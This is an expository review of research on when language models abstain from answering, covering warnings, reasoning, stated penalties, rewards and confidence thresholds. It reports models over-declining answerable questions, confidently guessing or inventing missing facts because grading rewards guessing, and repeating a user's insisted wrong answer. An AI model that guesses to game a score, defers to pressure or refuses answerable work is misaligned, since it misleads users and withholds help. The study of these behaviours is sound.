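Almost all of the two GPT-4 models' additional abstentions were on questions where the right answer was missing from the options. Mistral 7B's abstentions increased the most, and it was the worst at choosing which questions to decline. When the right answer was listed, its abstention rate rose by 47.8 percentage points and its share of right answers fell by 20 points, from 46.6% to 26.6%. If its other answers stayed the same overall, it would have got about 42% of the newly declined questions right, compared with 51% of all those it had answered before, so its choices were only slightly better than declining at random.

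The researchers wrote the extreme clause to put more pressure on the models, but five of the six abstained less under it than under the abstain clause. The researchers suggest that smaller models struggled with the extreme clause's longer, more complicated text. Adding five worked examples to the prompt cut Mistral's abstention rate under the abstain clause from 64.2% to 31.6%.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5 and counted any answer scored 3 or lower as an abstention. This made little difference on MMLU, where GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate under the standard version rose from 14.2% to 16.3%.

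Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, had a larger effect. GPT-4 Turbo declined 39.4% of the MMLU questions whose right answer was missing, up from 26.0%, and its accuracy on the other half, where the right answer was listed, rose from 77.0% to 80.8%. Greater caution alone wouldn't raise accuracy, so the reasoning probably helped the model work out an answer and notice when it wasn't on the list. On the Carnatic questions, GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate rose from 20.3% to 53.5%. Where the right answer was listed, it declined about 32 points more often, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell by only about 8 points, so it would have got most of the newly declined questions wrong.

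### The same warning with later models

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, reused the warning about prison and fines on three later models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. The 2,079 questions came from science and engineering exams with images and from long documents. The researchers made nearly half of them unanswerable by hiding or blurring evidence, adding contradictions or rewriting the question. The standard prompt included nothing about abstaining.

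Each cell gives the percentage without and then with the warning. The figures for answerable questions declined are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and questions | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Answerable, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | 1.2 → 41.7 | 0 → 5 | 60.7 → 59.7 |
| GPT-5, exams | 4.9 → 37.2 | 1 → 11 | 68.3 → 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, exams | 4.0 → 18.2 | 1 → 2 | 50.0 → 47.3 |
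| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0 → 71.2 | 2 → 9 | 67.3 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0 → 53.5 | 1 → 7 | 62.9 → 61.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, documents | 3.6 → 37.9 | 1 → 7 | 58.2 → 59.8 |

Most of the extra abstentions were on unanswerable questions. GPT-5 was also fairly good at choosing which answerable document questions to decline, abstaining about 6 points more often and losing less than 2 points of right answers. It chose less well on the exams, where it abstained about 10 points more often and lost 6.5 points of right answers, roughly what it would have lost by declining questions at random.

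Some of the jump may come from the scoring, because the researchers detected abstentions by searching for set phrases, and only the warning told the models to say "I Don't Know". They searched for a wide range of phrases, though, so abstentions that the search missed seem unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points.

In a separate run, the researchers left out the warning, asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and again counted answers scored 3 or lower as abstentions. By this measure, GPT-5's abstention rate was 58.6% on the unanswerable document questions and about 9% on the answerable ones, close to its rates of 53.5% and 7% when warned. So without the warning, GPT-5 gave many answers that it rated as doubtful, and the warning probably changed how it acted on doubt. The published rates don't show whether the two methods picked out the same questions, and the researchers chose the cut-off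 of 3 because it worked best on this test.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting had almost no effect on these models' abstention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable exam questions without it and 1.6% with it. But when Madhusudhan and colleagues told the model to first assess what evidence was present and what was missing, it declined 62.8% of them and still got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. Both results were better than those with the warning. On document questions, the same instruction led the model to decline 82.8% of the unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 67.3% to 46.4%.

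### Brief and detailed instructions for robots

Detailed instructions don't reliably make models better at choosing which questions to decline. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions that people might ask a household robot about what its camera has seen. They paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that the robot should decline, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets. Without special instructions, the best model declined 43% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 91% for people.

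They then tried two instructions. In the brief one, they told the model that a question might require abstention and that it should first decide whether to respond. In the detailed one, they described five reasons to abstain, with typical phrases for each. They tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on recorded video, and they also tested HM-EQA, an agent that explores a simulated home. The second column of figures is calculated from the published precision and recall.

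| System and instruction | Unanswerable, declined (%) | Answerable, declined (%) | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, none | 28.6 | 8.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, brief | 75.9 | 57.6 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, detailed | 61.9 | 41.2 | 21 |
| HM-EQA, none | 27.2 | 20.6 | 7 |
| HM-EQA, brief | 81.5 | 64.8 | 17 |
| HM-EQA, detailed | 99.5 | about 100 | about 0 |

Both instructions made the Qwen model decline far more questions of both kinds, but the difference between the two rates barely changed. With the brief instruction, the exploring agent was somewhat better at choosing which questions to decline. With the detailed one, it declined almost every question and got its highest F1 score, 66.4, because F1 doesn't count correct answers.

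Even when models abstain correctly, they may make little use of the image. Wu and colleagues trained a small text classifier to separate the two kinds of question without any images, and it was right 85% of the time. The detailed instruction lists phrases such as "Who put this here?", so a model could follow it by matching words.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a more general instruction in AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets, more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several families of open models. Without the instruction, the share of unanswerable questions that models declined (recall) ranged from nearly all on a set of questions with unknowable answers to almost none on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

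The instruction was a system prompt, text placed before the user's first message. It told the model not to guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or rested on a mistaken assumption. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. Precision had been close to 1 on most datasets, so the models still rarely declined answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a prompt like this doesn't fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. That seems too strong for the questions the models declined only when the prompt told them to, because they must have had some way of telling those questions from answerable ones.

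They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

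Accuracy rose slightly, while recall fell by 24 points on average, including on mathematics and science. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for correct answers biases them toward definite replies. But o1, another reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested an open model series called Tülu 3 at each stage of its training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered its average recall by only 0.01 to 0.02, so such training doesn't seem enough to cause a large drop on its own.

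Part of the drop might come from the test itself. After s1.1 finished reasoning, the researchers added the words "Final Answer:", which cue the model to answer. They describe no such cue for the ordinary models.

Reasoning length had a less consistent effect. When the researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens, longer reasoning improved accuracy, but recall stayed level on one mathematics set and fell on another. o1's recall on difficult science questions was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, and effort made almost no difference on two mathematics sets.

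The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. They expressed doubt about answerable questions too, so counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions lowered precision. The doubts are therefore weak evidence that the models knew when to abstain.

A comparison by Wu and colleagues helps separate a model's willingness to abstain from its ability to choose which questions to decline. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL 32B declined 31.3% of the unanswerable questions and, by the same calculation as before, 4.5% of the answerable ones. The version that reasons first declined 21.7% and 2.0%. If the model's doubt is normally distributed for each kind of question and it abstains above a single cut-off, the two distributions are about 1.2 standard deviations apart in the ordinary version and 1.3 in the reasoning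 version. On that assumption, the reasoning version separates the questions about as well but abstains only at a higher level of doubt. The pattern is different in the 2-billion-parameter model, where the reasoning version declined slightly more unanswerable questions and fewer answerable ones.

Telling a model to reason and training it to reason can affect abstention differently. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate in Abstain-QA, while the reasoning models made from Llama and Qwen abstained less than the original models. The effects of prompting also vary. For some of the small models that Guo and colleagues tested, writing out their reasoning reversed the effect of an extra "I don't know" option.

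### A confident earlier answer and an insistent user

Earlier messages in a conversation can change how often a model abstains, even when none of them tells it to be careful. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested four open models on hard questions written for search agents, which are models that look up documents before answering. They asked each model every question without documents and recorded its wrong answers. They then asked again with a fixed set of passages and, in some conditions, put the model's own wrong answer into the conversation. In one condition, an earlier assistant message stated the wrong answer as fact. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

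The next table shows the change in the abstention rate, in percentage points, compared with the same passages without such a claim. Neutral passages were on the topic and partial ones came from relevant documents, but neither contained the answer.

| Model | Confident assistant, neutral | Insisting user, neutral | Confident assistant, partial | Insisting user, partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
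| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 | −1.5 | −14.3 | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 | +0.5 | +38.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 | +21.1 | −2.9 | +15.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With neutral passages, the models had little chance of answering correctly. In a smaller companion experiment with such passages, one reply in 180 was correct. Abstaining was therefore the better response to nearly all the questions that Gemma stopped declining. Of the 383 questions it had declined when no one made a claim, it declined 190 again after the confident assistant message. It repeated the message's wrong answer on 160, gave a different wrong answer on 31 and failed to complete its reply on two. Because correct answers were so rare, gpt-oss lost almost none by abstaining 41 percentage points more often.

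When the passages did contain the answer, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4% if the user insisted on a wrong answer, and its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3% (about 41 questions). It had answered 34 of those questions correctly when the user made no claim. Nemotron almost never abstained, but it repeated the user's wrong answer 49% of the time.

The results in the table can't establish that models trust their own earlier statements and resist pushy users, because the two messages differ in who speaks, how strongly they state the claim and whether they ask for confirmation. Pagadala and colleagues point out that if gpt-oss replied that it couldn't confirm the claim, they could count that as an abstention, even though the model was partly responding to the user's request for confirmation and not to the original question.

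They did separate speaker from wording in a related experiment, in which two models could search and the same hedged guess came from either the user or the assistant. On average, the speaker made no difference to how often the models repeated the wrong guess, but Qwen3.5 repeated it 7 points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often. However, that experiment measured repetition, not abstention, and used only a hedged guess. Explaining the changes in abstention would require also testing the flat statement in the user's turn, with no request to confirm it.

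### Obedience or instability

Sensitivity to instructions can be a good thing. A user who says that mistakes would be disastrous is asking for a higher confidence threshold for answering, and a model whose abstention rate never changed would be ignoring that request. By this argument, GPT-5 mini was right to decline far more questions at Zong and colleagues' request. The model's ranking of questions by doubt should stay fixed, however, and Pan and colleagues found that it was fairly stable on average. GPT-5's confidence scores on the document questions also fit this account.

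Critics can reply that if a model is obeying what an instruction means, two instructions with the same meaning should produce similar abstention rates and mostly the same declined questions, apart from variation between runs. Abstain-QA roughly tests this, and some models do badly. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote out its reasoning on MMLU, it abstained on 53.8% of questions under the abstain clause and 13.5% under the extreme one.

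The two clauses aren't equivalent, however. "The slightest suspicion" may be a stricter standard than "super confident", and only the abstain clause includes an instruction for models that reason in writing to consider whether the right answer is missing. But if every model were following the literal wording, they should agree on which clause is stricter, and without written reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo abstained more under the extreme clause while the other five abstained more under the abstain clause. A better test would use paraphrases that people judge to be equivalent, run each one several times and compare which questions the models decline. Kumaran and colleagues' set of 20 paraphrases comes closer to this.

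Following instructions doesn't explain all of these results. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was told to decline questions it couldn't answer, but it began declining answerable ones just as readily. Gemma wasn't told to be less careful. It received the same passages that had led it to decline, along with a confident assistant message repeating an answer it had produced without evidence. Gemma had no way to detect that the earlier answer was baseless, and relying on one's own previous statement is often reasonable. Still, this is the clearest case here of abstention changing for a reason unrelated to what the user wants or what the evidence supports.

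Instructions to abstain when "unsure" do not specify how much doubt counts as unsure, so two models could follow them perfectly and still reasonably use different thresholds. Some of the variation in abstention rates between models and wordings therefore comes from vague instructions, which a stated penalty for wrong answers or a numerical confidence threshold would make more precise.

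## Stated rewards, penalties and confidence thresholds

If a prompt includes the penalty for a wrong answer, the model doesn't have to infer how cautious the user wants it to be. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose adding such a scoring rule to test questions because they think ordinary grading rewards guessing.

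Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and declining earns none, so always guessing maximizes the expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a passable answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, which would favour models that guess. The paper bases this argument on incentives and doesn't test it by retraining a model under different grading.

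Some tests penalise errors, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues call it an open rubric when the prompt states the scoring rule. For a threshold of 0.75, the added text begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and then states that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The best decisions are the same as under a 3-point penalty for each error. For a threshold of zero, the text tells the model never to abstain.

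That last instruction helps explain the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. In Kalai and colleagues' run without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini abstained on 2.6% and got 20.6% right. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so the gap in abstention mostly reflects when the models choose to answer, not what they know. GPT-5-mini also had good reason to decline, since it got only about 9% of the newly answered questions right, assuming its overall results on the other questions stayed the same.

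### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues then tested four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the table, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error subtracts the penalty shown. The abstention rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Abstained, no rule stated | Score, penalty 1, not stated | Score, penalty 1, stated | Score, penalty 3, stated | Score, penalty 9, stated |
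| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | about 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | about 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the scoring rule improved every model's score at a penalty of 1, and Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. However, the models still abstained far too little at penalties of 3 and 9, where each would have scored higher by declining every question.

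The researchers also tried a simple check: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 stated in the prompt, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other three models too. Disagreement between two answers evidently helps identify errors that the models don't abstain on when they answer only once.

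### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues found that models responded much less to the stakes. They tested ten models on GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from many fields). The stated penalty for an error ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so a model that maximised its score would answer above 9% confidence at the lowest penalty and only above 99% at the highest.

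The abstention rate barely changed as the threshold became stricter. The models' stated confidence barely changed either, so higher confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On GSM8K, answering nearly everything is usually sensible, but on the two harder sets it led to heavy losses.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain. They applied the score-maximising rule to each model's stated confidence and withheld answers whose confidence fell below the threshold. These results are for five of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above and scaled for the size of the penalty.

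| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

All ten models' scores rose, by 0.31 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have useful confidence signals but don't act on them. The gains support a weaker conclusion, because all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from answering less often, whether or not the confidence scores identified the errors.

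GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions with no penalty stated, yet it kept answering most HLE questions under severe penalties. The kind of question may matter more than the penalty. Models may treat an exam problem as something to attempt and an obscure fact as something they can either recall or not, though nobody has tested this directly. The prompts also differ, since Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, while a model given only a penalty has to work it out. But Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties in a small side experiment and saw similar performance, so the difference in prompts probably isn't the whole explanation.

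According to Moon's summary, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) falls between these results. Leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but their decisions still differed from the score-maximising ones. The models did better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Moon also notes that in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

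### Rewarding abstention

Zong and colleagues tried offering models a reward for abstaining and compared this with the plain "I don't know" instruction that had cut GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA to 29.0%. Under that plain instruction, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70.4% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. Llama's selective risk was only 12%, but it answered so few questions that this low risk is of little use.

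In their own prompt, I-CALM, the researchers ask the model to state its confidence, set payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining), and list five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. For comparison, they ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same number as I-CALM did. J measures how much more often a model abstains on questions it would have answered wrongly than on those it would have answered correctly.

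| Model | Answered, I-CALM | J, plain instruction | J, I-CALM | J, confidence ranking, same coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 0.345 | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 0.306 | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 0.006 | 0.490 | 0.275 |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement in J of 28.7% at matched coverage, but most of that comes from Llama, a small model. J improved by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini, and worsened by 8% for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than letting the model decide, with a selective risk of 32.3% compared with I-CALM's 35.5%.

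Removing one part of the prompt at a time shows what each contributes for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Answered | Selective risk | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

The payoffs and principles made the model decline more, mostly on questions it would have got wrong. By contrast, asking for confidence more than doubled the share of questions answered. Zong and colleagues think stating a confidence level helps the model avoid declining indiscriminately. It might also give the model another way to express doubt, since it can mark an answer "30%" instead of declining.

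The most revealing test used absurd payoffs. If a right answer earns α, an error costs β and an abstention earns γ, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (β + γ)/(α + β). The table compares this threshold with GPT-5 mini's behavior. The prompt apparently left out the five principles, since the first row matches that version. The share answered is calculated from the other published rates.

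| Right / wrong / abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Answered | Would-be errors declined | Would-be right answers declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never worth answering | 43% | 78% | 32% |

GPT-5 mini answered the same share of questions when the penalty was made 100 times larger, but 26 percentage points fewer when the reward for abstaining was increased by the same factor. Zong and colleagues therefore conclude that the reward had the stronger effect. But the model wasn't maximising its score in either case. It still answered more than two in five questions when abstaining earned 40 points and answering earned at most 1.

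Penalties had some effect on the model. At each fixed reward the researchers tried, it abstained more with a penalty of 1 than with no penalty. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same factor had little effect, as it should, because the best decision stays the same.

### Changing the threshold and changing the wording

Moon varied the threshold and the offer to abstain separately. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three stages of training in four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave each one 500 factual questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. Some prompts used Kalai and colleagues' rule word for word, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". The table shows abstention rates in percent, including those of some larger models that Moon tested separately.

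| Model | No rule | Rule, 0.5 | Rule, 0.75 | Rule, 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.75 | Line, 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
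| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should raise it.

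The model that already declines 93% of questions can't decline many more, so a ceiling might explain its flat result with the line. Four of the other models, with abstention rates between 38% and 66%, could have declined many more questions, but their rates rose by 3.4 points at most.

Moon also tried other wordings at the same threshold of 0.75, plus one with no threshold.

| Wording | Average abstention rate |
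| --- | --- |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| Say "I don't know" if you don't know, with no threshold | 55% |
| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |
| Mistakes cost 3 points, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule alone | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule plus a request for a short reply | 9% |

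The four wordings that give the model an exact phrase for declining have the four highest abstention rates. The model may be treating the phrase as a suggested reply, though the wordings differ in other ways too. The "I abstain" line also restricts the format, but a format restriction alone probably doesn't raise abstention, because the request for a short reply lowered it.

### Answering only at the stricter threshold

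Average rates can hide what happens to individual questions, so Moon also counted reversals, where a model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a higher one. If the model's estimate p of its chance of being right doesn't depend on the stated threshold, declining at 0.5 means that p is at most 0.5, so even a badly overconfident model must also decline at 0.9.

Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording with five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and found such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions. The share ranged from 1.4% for one OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3 7B.

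A model could produce reversals and still be using the threshold if the prompt changes p, the model's estimate of its chance of being right. For example, it might put that chance at 45% after reading a prompt that mentions 50%, and at 95% after reading one that mentions 90%. It would then abstain at the lower threshold and answer at the higher one, following the rule both times, but its estimate would depend on a number unrelated to the question.

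The decisions might also be noisy. Moon always took the most probable token, so repeating the same prompt should give the same reply, but changing one number in the prompt could still change the decision on a question close to the threshold. OLMo 3's decisions vary a lot when Moon samples its replies. If it had declined at random 70% of the time at each of the five thresholds, about 71% of the questions would have shown a reversal. The observed 40% is well below that, but the decisions are still far from consistent. However, such noise should roughly cancel out across questions, so it doesn't easily explain why average abstention fell by 5.5 points.

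With the "I abstain" line, reversals dropped to an average of 2.0% across three thresholds. A fixed belief could explain these flat results if the models put their chance of being right below 50% on almost every question. For OLMo 3, that would mean 483 of the 500 questions, and it got only 32% of those right when forced to answer. But it stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, so its decisions and its stated confidence can't reflect the same belief.

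### Giving the model the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. To remove that difficulty, Moon showed each model its own answer to one of 50 questions, along with the probability that the answer was correct and the rule. The model then only had to compare two numbers to decide whether to give the answer or abstain.

A model scores 1 on this test if it follows the threshold exactly and 0 if it ignores it. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Low scores don't always mean that a model ignored the threshold, because a model that became gradually more willing to answer as the stated probability rose, with its midpoint at the threshold, could score 0.22, or only 0.05 if the change was more gradual still. Tulu 3 moved in the wrong direction as the threshold rose, while the released OLMo 3 moved in the right direction. OLMo 3 became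 more likely than not to give the answer at stated probabilities of 55%, 64% and 68% when the threshold was 50%, 75% and 90%, a shift of 13 points instead of the required 40.

Some models may not have fully relied on the probability they were given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, while OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability.

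When Moon posed the same choice without a real question or answer, the average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. So Tulu 3 can compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but it mostly stops doing so when given a real question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also found better decisions when the choice was presented alone.

Even a model that can use a supplied probability may not apply the threshold to its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on 20 real questions each. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. The models may lack a good estimate of their own accuracy, or may not use one unless the prompt supplies a probability.

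### Whether a reward exists and how large it is

In Kalai and colleagues' wording, the threshold is a reward for abstaining, so Moon's flat results seem to conflict with the strong effect of rewards in I-CALM. Moon suggests that both can be true if whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than how much it does. Moon's averages fit this explanation, since adding the rule at a threshold of 0.5 raised abstention from 4% to 24%, and increasing the reward after that didn't raise it further. In I-CALM, though, GPT-5 mini did abstain more when Zong and colleagues multiplied the reward by 100.

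The studies also used different models. Moon's have 3 to 32 billion parameters and publicly available weights, so we can't infer much from the results about leading commercial models. Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models generally abstained more at higher thresholds, but when Moon tested four of the small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. In three of the open families, the larger model also responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability.

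Models may therefore get better at following a threshold as their general ability improves, but results from RiskEval, Wang and colleagues' test, suggest that ability is not the only factor. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini are much stronger than Moon's models, yet they hardly adjusted to penalties between 0.1 and 100. Testing the same models with both wordings, on both factual and exam questions, would help show whether the difference comes from the model, the prompt or the task. These studies tested frontier models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

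### Applying the threshold outside the model

When a model doesn't follow a confidence threshold, software around it can enforce the threshold. Moon first told each checkpoint never to abstain and collected its answer. In a new chat, Moon asked the checkpoint whether that answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Moon then used questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimate of how often such answers are right. The software showed the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold.

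The next table compares this with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold value for abstaining.

| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, external threshold | Right among answered, line | Right among answered, external | Difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.067 |
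| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.004 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | +0.006 |

The external method answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, because it compares the same fixed estimate with a higher value. It clearly helped at 0.5. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as always abstaining. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the external method wasn't clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. Its advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more of the questions that were worth answering.

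Those results use estimates fitted to labels from the test questions, excluding the question being scored. When estimates fitted on TriviaQA were applied to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, using the external threshold led to answers on 29% of questions and scored 0.071 below the "I abstain" line, and also below always abstaining. When estimates fitted on PopQA were applied to TriviaQA, the method was conservative and beat the line by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5. Refitting moves the cut-off without changing how the method ranks the answers. A developer would therefore need labelled questions similar to those users will ask. The released OLMo 3 achieved a positive score at 0.75 with 200 labelled questions but not with 100.

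Terven and colleagues improved on a calibrated filter like Moon's by training a separate component to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. On TriviaQA, this raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, from 23.0% to 14.5%. Answering more questions with fewer errors requires better selection, so the component had learned something that the model's own judgement missed. But when the researchers reused the TriviaQA calibration on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the component still scored below always abstaining.

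### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer. In the training examples, which used 2,276 TriviaQA questions, the model answered when its estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold and said "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later version with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This table gives the share of questions each version answered and the share it would have answered if the threshold had been applied externally.

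| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, so it hadn't learned to answer less as the threshold rises. The version trained on four did answer less at each higher threshold, and it reversed its decision on only 0.1% of questions, even at thresholds it hadn't seen. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at an unseen threshold matched the rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. It also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

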